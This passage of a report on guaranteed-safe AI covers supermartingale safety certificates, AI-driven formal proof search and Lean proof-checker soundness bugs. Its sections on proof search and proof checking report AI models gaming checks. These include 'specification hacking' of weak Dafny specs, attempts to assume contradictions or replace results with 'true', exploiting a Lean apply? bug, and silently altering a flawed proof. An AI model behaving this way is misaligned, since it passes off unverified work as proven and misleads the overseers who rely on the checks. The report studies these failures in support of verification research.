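This factor is exactly 1 at p = 0.55 and falls as p rises, to about 0.96 at p = 0.65, so the proof covers the whole interval. It also covers a chance that varies within the interval from hour to hour, even if an opponent sets it each hour after seeing the charge, because condition 3 concerns only one hour at a time. The starting charge must now be at least ln 10,000 / ln(11/9) = 45.9, so the operator needs 46 units, twice as many as before.

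If the operator allows a 1 in 100,000 chance that the interval misses the true value, 0.00009 is left for the proof. With 46 units the proven limit is 0.000098, which is slightly too high, but 47 units lower it to 0.000080, which is enough. Of these 47 units, 23 are needed because the operator doesn't know p precisely, and one because the interval may be wrong. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) addresses the general problem, in which the probabilities in a model depend on unknown parameters.

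All this assumes that the store never fills up. A real battery does, and then no starting charge meets a requirement about all future hours, because a long enough run of losses will come sooner or later. The operator has to set a period, such as a year. If V can rise on average by at most c per hour, then V plus c times the hours remaining is a supermartingale, and so

P(unsafe within n hours) ≤ V(x₀) + cn.

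Suppose a battery holds 50 units and the chance of a gain is again 0.6. When the battery is full, a gain is wasted, so the average of V an hour later is 1.2 times its current value. This makes c equal to 0.2 × (2/3)⁵⁰, or about 3 in 10 billion. Over a year of 8,760 hours, this adds 0.000003 to the risk, and 23 starting units are still enough. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops conditions for limits over a fixed period.

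The operator can also use Ville's inequality as an alarm. In the version of the store that never fills, if the model is right, V has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. A store that starts with 23 units reaches that point when it falls to 11. If that happens, either the operator has been unlucky or the model is wrong. If the chance of a gain were really 0.45, the alarm would sound after about five days on average, leaving enough charge for nearly five more. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking certificates while a system runs.

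### Weather, temperature and switches

A stochastic hybrid system combines chance, continuous change and discrete switches. Its certificate needs a separate formula for each discrete setting, and condition 3 has to average over possible switches as well as gains and losses.

Suppose the store gains in 90 per cent of windy hours but only 30 per cent of calm ones, and each hour the weather changes with probability 0.2. Windy and calm spells then last five hours on average, and in the long run the store still gains in 60 per cent of hours. One certificate is V = 0.85ˣ in windy weather and V = 1.6 × 0.85ˣ in calm weather. After dividing out 0.85ˣ, the two checks are:

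- Windy: (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1/0.85) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 1.6) = 0.989, which is below 1.
- Calm: (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7/0.85) × (0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2) = 1.596, which is below 1.6.

This certificate requires 57 starting units if the weather is windy and 60 if it is calm. A better choice of numbers would lower these figures somewhat, but the store needs far more than 23 units because losses now come in spells.

Real systems also have continuous variables such as battery temperature. The average in condition 3 then becomes an integral over the random disturbances, and there are infinitely many states to check. For systems described by polynomials, engineers can sometimes find V by convex optimisation, but this scales poorly with the number of variables. If a neural network controls the system, nobody can guess a suitable formula by looking at the equations.

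### A learner and a verifier

The usual approach is to make V a neural network too. A learner proposes a V, a verifier looks for a state where V breaks one of the conditions, and the learner trains again on any state the verifier finds. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists or when time runs out. If time runs out, the system may still be safe, but this has not been proved.

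*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) builds such a loop for controllers that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. It strengthens condition 3 to require that V fall on average by at least a fixed amount each step until the system reaches the target. This rules out runs that stay safe but never reach the target. The learner trains the controller and V together.

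The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it covers the state space with a grid. At each grid point, it divides the possible disturbances into small intervals and calculates an upper limit on the average next value of V. It then requires V to fall by more than τK, where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point and

K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

The three Ls are limits on how steeply V, the system's dynamics and the controller can change between states. Moving a distance τ from a grid point can reduce the fall in V by at most τK. If V falls by more than that at the grid point, it must also fall at every state within τ of it. When a point fails the test, the verifier sends it back to the learner and makes the grid finer.

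Žikelić and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks, each with two state variables and a time limit of three hours. The highest probabilities of success they could prove were 93.3 per cent for a simple linear system with noise, 92.1 per cent for balancing an inverted pendulum, and 90.4 per cent for steering between two obstacles. An older kind of certificate, which deals with reaching the target first and safety afterwards, gave 83.4 and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and no guarantee on the third. These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the controllers may do much better in practice, but even a guarantee of 93.3 per cent allows a failure rate 670 times the operator's limit.

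A second experiment started from three poorly trained controllers. The learner could not certify any of them without changing them. When it was allowed to adjust them, it proved bounds of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for obstacle avoidance, but it still failed on the pendulum. It seems easier to build a controller with a proof in mind than to prove something about an existing one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify systems that companies have already trained.

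### Strict limits and long tasks

A stricter limit on risk is harder to verify. On the scale that Žikelić and colleagues use, V is at most 1 at the start, and to prove a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, it has to be at least 10,000 in every unsafe state. If the start and the unsafe region are close together, V must rise very steeply between them, so K is large and the grid has to be very fine. One remedy is to have the network represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 9.2. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites work by Badings, Koops and colleagues on logarithmic certificates.

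*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) gets a better limit from the same certificate. If V has to reach λ before the system becomes unsafe, the standard limit on the risk is 1/λ. But if the system moves only a short distance at a time, V can't jump to λ in one step. If V needs at least N steps to reach λ, and shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 at each step, the risk is at most γᴺ/λ. In the paper's example, a 99.9 per cent guarantee would require a λ of about 100 instead of 1,000.

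The new formula is sound, but that example overstates the gain in the test environment, which is a square three units wide. The example keeps the steepness of V at 5. Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, so no two points in the square are more than six units apart, and a V of that steepness can rise by at most 30. Reaching 100 would take a steeper V and fewer steps.

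An agent has to cross a floor plan of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every step. The 2022 method couldn't certify a single controller for the whole journey, and the controller it started from sometimes hit a wall. Žikelić and colleagues therefore split the journey into shorter trips between rooms, with a time limit of four hours for each, and proved success probabilities between 57.7 and 75.1 per cent for nine of them. The best complete route joined three trips, and its guarantee, the product of the guarantees for those trips, was 33.0 per cent.

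This is real progress, but it also shows how quickly guarantees weaken when a task has several stages.

### Faster results without chance

Loops of this kind run much faster when the model contains no randomness. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) replace the grid with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches symbolically for values that break a condition and can prove that there are none. They ran their tool ten times on each of 17 deterministic problems, and the successful runs took between 0.19 and 124 seconds on average, depending on the problem.

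Sixteen of the problems had only two or three state variables. The other had eight, and it was the slowest on average and the least reliable, succeeding in seven runs out of ten. Verification took about three-quarters of its time. The number of variables isn't all that matters, though, since one run on a three-variable problem took 312 seconds, longer than any successful run on the eight-variable one.

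Computer hardware provides the best evidence that certificates can compete with established methods. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained networks to prove that circuit designs obey rules, such as that every request gets a response. The certificate is a number that never rises as the circuit runs and falls each time the circuit passes certain checkpoints on the way to breaking the rule. Because the number can't fall forever, no run can break the rule. A solver confirms this by checking a single step of the circuit from every possible state.

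Giacobbe and colleagues compared their prototype with four mature tools on 194 standard tasks. With time limits of under five hours, it completed on average 60 per cent more tasks than ABC and 34 per cent more than nuXmv, both academic tools, and 11 per cent more than the better of the two commercial tools. It was at least ten times faster than the academic tools on about a third of the tasks. The developers ran the comparison themselves, but they used public designs and strong competitors. However, the proofs don't set a limit on a probability, because the circuits are deterministic and the property either holds on every run or doesn't.

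### Checking every state instead

An older method of calculating the probability needs no inspired guess. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm takes a model with finitely many states, lists them all, and calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each. For the 50-unit battery, it would keep a table of 51 probabilities, one for each level of charge from 0 to 50. To cover a year, it would update the table 8,760 times, once for each hour, working back from the last. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly, and the result is the actual risk in the model, not just an upper limit. If the chance of a gain is known only to lie within an interval, the checker uses the least favourable value at each step.

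For a system as small as the store, this is the better method. The two methods are closely related because, over an unlimited period, the exact probability of ever reaching an unsafe state meets all three conditions for V, so a perfect certificate always exists. A model checker writes out this probability as a table, whereas a learner looks for a compact formula that approximates it. The exact probability may change abruptly between neighbouring states, which a neural network's output can't do. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) examines which conditions a continuous certificate can always meet. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers more complicated requirements, such as that the store must always recover after a low charge.

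Tables quickly become impractical. Ten such batteries have 51¹⁰ combined states, or about 120 quadrillion, and storing one probability for each would take nearly a million terabytes. Researchers call this growth in the number of states state-space explosion.

Continuous variables add a second difficulty because the modeller first has to divide them into finitely many cells. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes how to do this without losing soundness. The modeller calculates how far the finite model can differ from the original, then tightens the specification by that amount. Alternatively, the modeller can include the error as a range for each transition probability, which gives the finite model the same form as a Knightian world model. If the result is inconclusive, the modeller uses smaller cells. Abate reports that current algorithms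 find either small models slowly or large ones quickly. The error also typically builds up with every step, so a longer period needs more cells, while a certificate can cover an unlimited period without extra computation.

Simulation avoids the state explosion because the number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. If a store survived all of 138,000 simulated years, the operator could reject a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. For a fixed period and known probabilities, this is strong evidence, and a developer would need a good reason to seek a proof instead, such as a requirement with no end date or a Knightian model, where no number of random runs covers every choice an opponent might make.

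### Why a national grid is still out of reach

With 100 grid points along each axis, a system with two variables has 10,000 points to check. One with eight variables has 10¹⁶, which would take more than 300 years to check at a million points a second. The verifier also has to divide random disturbances into cells, so every independent source of noise adds another dimension. Satisfiability solvers don't need a uniform grid, but the time they take can also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

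This growth can be avoided for some large systems. If the ten batteries have no limit on capacity, V can be the sum of (2/3)ˣ over all of them. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so V meets condition 3 if each of its ten terms does. If every battery starts with 29 units, the probability that any of them ever runs empty is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds even if the batteries share the same wind, provided that each still has a 0.6 chance of a gain every hour whatever has happened before. For 500 batteries, 39 units each would be enough to give the same limit, and the proof would have 500 short steps, whereas a table of the combined states would need more than 10⁸⁵⁰ entries.

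The shortcut works because no battery affects another, whereas the parts of a national grid all interact. A fault on one line shifts power to others within moments, generators speed up or slow down together, and protective switches open in response. Even a simple model gives each large generator two continuous variables, the angle and speed of its rotor. A hundred generators therefore have 200 variables, and checking just two values of each would mean more than 10⁶⁰ combinations. Forty circuit breakers, each open or closed, multiply that number by about a trillion. The learner-verifier proofs by Žikelić and colleagues, which do handle chance, cover two variables.

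Engineers could instead use assume-guarantee reasoning and certify one region at a time. That removes most of the variables, but the proof then has to hold for the worst behaviour that the assumptions about neighbouring regions allow, including combinations that the real grid would never produce. Widening a single probability from 0.6 to the range 0.55 to 0.65 doubled the charge that the store needed. A region certified this way could need more reserve power than anyone would pay for.

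## How much of the proof search can AI do?

The certificate for the energy store is one line long, and anyone who guesses that it has the form rˣ can find it in minutes. The software that runs the store might have tens of thousands of lines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, gives typical ratios of three to ten lines of proof for each line of code. Few people can write such proofs, so proponents of GS AI want AI systems to find them.

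### Propose, check, revise

The search starts from a formal statement without a proof. A language model writes a proof, and a proof checker either accepts it or returns an error. The model uses the error to try again, until the checker accepts a proof or the attempts run out.

For example, condition 3 for the store requires 0.6rˣ⁺¹ + 0.4rˣ⁻¹ ≤ rˣ with r = 2/3. A model's first draft of the proof might rewrite r × rˣ⁻¹ as rˣ. Lean rejects this step because it defines 0 − 1 as 0 for whole numbers, so the two sides differ when x = 0. The error message shows the equation Lean couldn't confirm. The second draft adds that x is at least 1, since condition 3 applies only to a store that isn't empty, and Lean accepts it.

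A wrong proof wastes only computing time, so a model can be useful even if it fails very often. Goedel-Prover, one of the systems Tan reviews, made as many as 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one of 25,600 would succeed about 92 per cent of the time.

Splitting the proof into lemmas, or intermediate results, helps even more. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the model has a 30 per cent chance of proving each one. It would get all five right in only about one attempt in 400, so the chance that at least one of 50 attempts at the whole proof succeeds is about 11 per cent. If the checker confirms each lemma separately, ten attempts at each are enough to finish the proof 87 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) broke hard theorems into smaller steps this way. But the calculation assumes that somebody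 has already chosen the right five lemmas, which is often the hardest part.

### Training on accepted proofs

Developers can also use the checker to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, the checker marks the attempts so that nobody has to, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean.

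Tan used a version that compares attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those two. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them, so the training problems must be ones it can sometimes solve.

Training of this kind also rewards the model for exploiting a bad specification. Tan trained open-source models to write verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but much of the apparent skill was "specification hacking", in which the models wrote programs that satisfied a weak formal specification without doing the intended task. Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their work after seeing the verifier's messages. The success rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

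The same would happen with a careless specification for the store. If it required only that the store never run empty, a model could learn to write control software that meets it by cutting off every customer. The proof would be valid, and more training would make such proofs more common.

### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, AI systems can now do most of the proof search for many hard theorems. Seed-Prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems written in formal languages, in August 2025. Tan reports that its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved nearly 88 per cent.

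Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, runs a harder test called the *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. It uses theorems that the organisers hoped would mostly be beyond public models at launch. According to Lean FRO, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover had solved 264 of them by late November 2026, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had only recently settled. The organisers prefer theorems with a published informal proof, so the score measures skill at turning known arguments into formal proofs more than skill at finding new arguments. Formalising known arguments is still useful for GS AI, because an engineer often has an informal reason to think a design is safe and lacks only the formal proof.

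OpenAI has applied its models to unsolved problems. In August 2026 it released solutions to ten of them, produced by an early version of its model Astra. According to Quartz (2026), each came with a Lean proof that had no unproved steps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the results a "selection". Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve, so the results show what the model can sometimes do but not how often it succeeds. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. That makes them weaker evidence of originality but doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid.

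In September OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The company said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the formal proof differs from the written one. One estimate in the written proof needs bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five, so the Lean version is weaker. It also rests on a different argument. The researchers showed how easily this happens by giving Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write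 that proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the checker accepted the result.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. For a GS AI guarantee, the Lean proof is nearly all that matters, since nobody needs an English version. But an auditor might read an English explanation and wrongly believe that the checker had confirmed it. An engineer who took the stronger estimate from such an explanation and used it elsewhere would be relying on something nobody had formally proved.

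### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. If each group answers one problem, the model produced claimed solutions to about 9 per cent of them. This release was more informative than the one in August because OpenAI gave the number of attempts, but the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants it to publish the failed problems too. Without them, nobody can tell which kinds of problem the model is bad at.

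OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Lean would have rejected an argument with such a sign error. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first.

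Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version by the end of November. Anyone can rerun those proofs, though a person still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the problem. The rest depend on specialists being willing to read them. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

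Later in October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it, so outsiders can't yet count the claim as evidence of what AI can do in proof search.

### Proofs about programs

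Proofs about software matter more for GS AI, and models score lower on them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. In vericoding, a model gets only a specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. Nine general-purpose models each had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the error messages after each failure.

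| Language | Tasks scored | Best single model | At least one of nine models | At least one, Verina tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% | 46.8% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% | 25.4% |

People usually quote the figures in the fourth column. Ammann, for instance, cites them in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* as a sign that AI proof search is reaching real software. In that column, a task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so a developer using one model should expect the lower figures in the third column. The fourth-column figures also cover only 6,861 of the 12,504 tasks, because Bursuc and colleagues left out tasks that failed their quality checks and counted 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications separately.

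The differences between languages come partly from how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny, the model writes the program and a few hints, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats, and an automatic solver fills in the routine steps. Verus also uses a solver, but it deals with machine details that Dafny's idealised numbers avoid, such as numbers growing too large for their memory slots. Verus is also newer, so models have seen fewer examples. In Lean, the model must supply more of the steps, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned Lean mainly from mathematics.

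Conventional automation can narrow this gap. Lean FRO (2026) compares the commands in a Lean proof to moves in a game, and argues that stronger commands shorten proofs and so make AI provers more powerful. For example, if each command replaced five lines, the 20-line proof described earlier would need only four moves. With 100 choices at each move, the search would shrink from 100²⁰ possible sequences to 100⁴, or 100 million.

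The last column of the table covers tasks from Verina, the set of short programming problems mentioned earlier. These tasks are nearly the same in all three languages, yet the gap between the languages is just as wide, so the choice of tasks explains little of it. The languages don't always rank in the same order, however. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the models solved 12.9 per cent in Lean and 4.8 per cent in Verus.

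### What a benchmark score is worth

Some of the successes are trivial. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original. So in almost a quarter of these cases, the model had proved something other than what the original task required. The researchers also had to block cheating, such as telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, or replacing the required result with "true".

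Contamination is harder to measure. Many of the source problems had been public for years, so a model may have seen a task and its solution during training. But the nine models together solved 77.9 per cent of the Dafny tasks newly made from the documentation of a numerical library, and 71.9 per cent of those from an older public collection. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but memory of published proofs doesn't seem to explain most of the Dafny score. Memory may explain more of the same paper's results on the older collection's original test, in which models add the proof to an existing program. The best single model's score on that test rose from 68 to 89 per cent in just over a year, and the tasks were public throughout.

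A proof is valid even if the model memorized it, so contamination does no harm to someone who only wants a certificate. Contamination matters when people use a benchmark score to predict how the model will do on control software that nobody has verified before.

Later tests with parts of the benchmark suggest that success depends heavily on the procedure around the model. In *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark*, Zhang (2026) concluded in January that language models "aren't great at writing Lean proofs out the box". Tan kept the same base model and added software that splits a task into subgoals, looks up relevant lemmas and repairs failed proofs. On a pilot set of Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark, the success rate rose from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent. On Verina, a similar procedure solved only 7 of 42 tasks that earlier attempts had failed to solve.

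Scores also fall when the model has to write the specification. In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks in Lean, a system must produce a program, a proof and a specification equivalent to a hidden one. The best entry on Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, which used Claude 3.7, solved one task. That model is from early 2025, so the figure is out of date. But even when Bursuc and colleagues gave nine somewhat newer models the specifications for the same tasks, the models together solved only 8.1 per cent.

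### The zlib port

The best-known verified program by an AI system is a version of zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. A general-purpose AI rewrote it from C into Lean, passed the test suite, and proved the result correct, as Lean's chief architect describes in de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. The main theorem has a simple meaning. For every file smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level,

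decompress(compress(file, level)) = file.

Testing could not establish this, because there are too many possible files. The work is also much larger than the benchmark tasks, most of which need fewer than 100 lines of code.

The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation. The Lean port does compress files, but this theorem doesn't prove that it does. The theorem also covers only files that the port itself has compressed, and an attacker could send a damaged file that no compressor would produce.

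An independent test found problems of this kind. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a Claude agent spending a weekend fuzzing the port, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs. After more than 105 million runs, the agent found two bugs. According to the conclusion reproduced on the blog jmason.ie (2026), the proofs covered neither. One bug let an attacker make the program stop working, and nobody had written a specification to rule that out. The other was in the C++ code that runs every compiled Lean program, which the proofs assume is correct.

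This is a good result for such a widely used kind of program, and the attack is better evidence than the developers' own tests would be. But it is only one success, and nobody has published a count of similar attempts that failed. The AI also wrote a new program, which it could design to make the proof easier. The original C library remains unverified, so its users don't benefit until they switch to the new program.

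### From functions to codebases

A benchmark task provides the statement to prove and all the relevant code, but in a large system the model first has to find intermediate statements that make the proof possible.

Suppose the store's software must keep the charge from falling below five units, the hospital's reserve. Each hour it may order a discharge of one unit, which takes effect an hour later, but only if at least five units will remain. Nothing else changes the charge. The software meets the requirement, but a prover can't establish this by checking one hour at a time, because the requirement alone doesn't rule out a store with five units and a discharge already ordered. That store would meet the requirement now and violate it an hour later.

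The proof needs a stronger statement, which programmers call an invariant. Here, the invariant is that the charge minus any pending discharge is at least five. It is true at the start, remains true from each hour to the next, and implies the promise. A supermartingale certificate plays a similar role for systems that involve chance.

The promise doesn't mention discharges that have been ordered but haven't happened yet. A model can infer that they matter in a 20-line function, but in a large codebase the code that delays them may be in another file. If a maintenance routine can also order discharges, the invariant has to count those too, so a programmer who adds such a routine later may break many finished proofs at once.

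Mathematicians also have to invent intermediate statements, and OpenAI's results are evidence that AI systems can do this. But a mathematical proof usually starts from definitions that many people have already tested, such as those in Mathlib, while every large program has its own definitions. Tan adds that there is orders of magnitude less verified code than formal mathematics, so models have fewer examples to learn from. Proving a hard theorem is therefore only moderate evidence that a model could verify a large control program, even if each step of that program's proof is easy.

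Tan built Dalek-Bench from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptographic library that the messaging service Signal uses. The tasks require a model to work across a whole repository. Tan describes the first results as weak, although the same approach had done well on small tasks.

Models also have trouble with the definitions on which invariants depend. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptographic software company Succinct, reports that Claude couldn't formalise the idea of an interactive protocol, so the engineers designed the main abstractions by hand and let the model fill them in. Claude also repeatedly reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists". For the store, this is the difference between having some safe setting for every kind of weather and having one setting that is safe in all weathers. A checker would accept a valid proof of either,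 and Succinct's engineers spent most of their time revising definitions.

In June 2026 Lean FRO described Signal Shot, a larger test now under way. Lean FRO, Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation are working to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean, using AI alongside conventional proof automation. Success would be stronger evidence than the zlib port, because the proofs would have to cover code that people already use.

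## What must proof checkers and their infrastructure do at this scale?

Ten AI agents built and verified the zlib port on their own, as kirancodes.me describes, and ARIA is planning for fleets of such agents. At that scale nobody will read most of the proofs, so the guarantee depends on the program that checks them.

At this scale, even a rare bug in a proof checker matters. Suppose a bug makes the checker accept one wrong proof in ten million. A specialist who writes a few thousand proofs in a career will probably never encounter it. But if 10,000 agents each submit 1,000 wrong proofs a day, there is a 63 per cent chance that the checker accepts at least one on the first day.

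Agents also search longest for a proof when the controller is unsafe, which is when accepting a false proof does the most harm. They may find a valid proof for a safe controller and stop, but an unsafe one has no valid proof, so they keep trying until time runs out, and any proof the checker accepts is false. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit a bug in the checker, just as it can teach one to exploit a weak specification.

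### How a small kernel checks a proof

People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as a series of commands, such as "simplify" or "split into cases". A large body of software runs these commands to produce a fully detailed proof in a much simpler language. Only the kernel, the smallest and most trusted part of Lean according to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), has to check the detailed proof.

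Suppose the library contains a theorem called Step, which says that for every charge c, if c ≥ 6 then c − 1 ≥ 5. A detailed proof that 7 − 1 ≥ 5 consists of Step, the number 7, and a proof P that 7 ≥ 6. The kernel then does the following:

1. It looks up Step and puts 7 in place of c, which gives "if 7 ≥ 6, then 7 − 1 ≥ 5".
2. It works out what P proves and confirms that this is 7 ≥ 6.
3. It concludes that 7 − 1 ≥ 5.
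4. It compares this conclusion with the theorem it was asked to check, and accepts the proof only if the two match.

A long proof repeats steps like these many times. A bug in the software that carries out the commands normally does no harm, because the kernel still checks its output. The comparison in step 4 can be difficult because two expressions may look different and still be equal by definition, as 7 − 1 and 6 are, so the kernel has to do some calculation.

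### What else has to be trusted

A Lean proof may rely on three standard axioms, but anyone can add more. An axiom stating that the store never runs empty would prove the operator's theorem in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a strict checking procedure rejects any proof that uses a nonstandard axiom.

The standard axioms might conceivably contradict each other. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that this is the only way they could prove a typical safety claim that is false. If the claim "no run of this program breaks the rule" is false, some particular run breaks it, and a simple calculation can confirm that. The axioms can prove the result of that calculation, so if they also proved the claim, they would contradict each other.

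The compiler is a more practical worry. Lean's native_decide command lets a proof use the answer from a compiled program instead of having the kernel do a long calculation. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) warn that this requires trusting the whole compiler, and that known compiler bugs have yielded proofs of false statements. The kernel is also a compiled program that uses other software. Lean's portable Linux releases used a 2010s version of the arithmetic library GMP until August 2026, when the developers replaced it because older versions can give wrong results in rare cases. Hardware can fail too, but rerunning the check on a second machine is a simple precaution.

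Lastly, somebody has to translate the real code into a formal model. Suppose the store's software keeps the charge in a single byte, which holds numbers from 0 to 255. If the translation treats it as an ordinary whole number, Lean can prove that adding a unit always raises the recorded charge. But in the real program, 255 + 1 gives 0. The kernel can't detect this error because it checks only the proof about the model.

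### Proofs that passed for the wrong reason

The 2025 model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced several proofs that passed because of a bug in old versions of Lean. The command apply?, which searches the library for a useful theorem, could leave a gap in a proof and suppress the usual warning. Lean then reported success although the kernel had not properly checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among the model's claimed results. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof from a separate test in which the same model appeared to use ordinary induction but relied on apply? at the hard step. The model could have learned to exploit the bug without understanding it, since training only had to reward attempts that happened to use it.

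That bug was outside the kernel. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of bugs in the kernel itself and in the software it runs on, each of which made it possible to prove anything.

| First fixed | What was wrong | Did other checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Stray variables in certain definitions | Yes, checking in a separate process did |
| 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested data types | A second checker, nanoda, did, until someone combined the bug with one in nanoda |
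| 21 August | Stored results of earlier comparisons | Yes, nanoda did |
| 21 August | Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | nanoda didn't; another checker, lean4lean, probably would |
| 21 August | A counter that overflowed | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

GPT-5.6 Sol helped uncover the first bug, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The second became public through Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof passed the kernel and used no extra axioms. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1,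 and quotes de Moura as saying that this is going to keep happening.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, reported the last three, which the company's internal models had found. The error involving stored comparisons is the most instructive. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition is reliable when the answer is yes, but it misses some true equalities. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it would also match A with C, even if the direct test missed that equality. Its answer therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, explains how a crafted proof used this inconsistency to derive a contradiction, which showed that the kernel was unsound.

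The counter failed in the same way as the store's single byte. Lean used a 32-bit number to count the references to each object, and the count wrapped round to zero after about 4.3 billion. Forcing it to wrap could corrupt the kernel's memory.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in a function for cutting up text. Again, the kernel was not at fault. Trail of Bits found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

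The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that the three OpenAI bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who check only their own work. But GS AI plans to accept proofs from untrusted systems, which could construct such input. The people who found these bugs reported them, and each fix makes it harder to get an invalid proof past the kernel, but nobody knows how many bugs remain.

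### Second checkers and other defences

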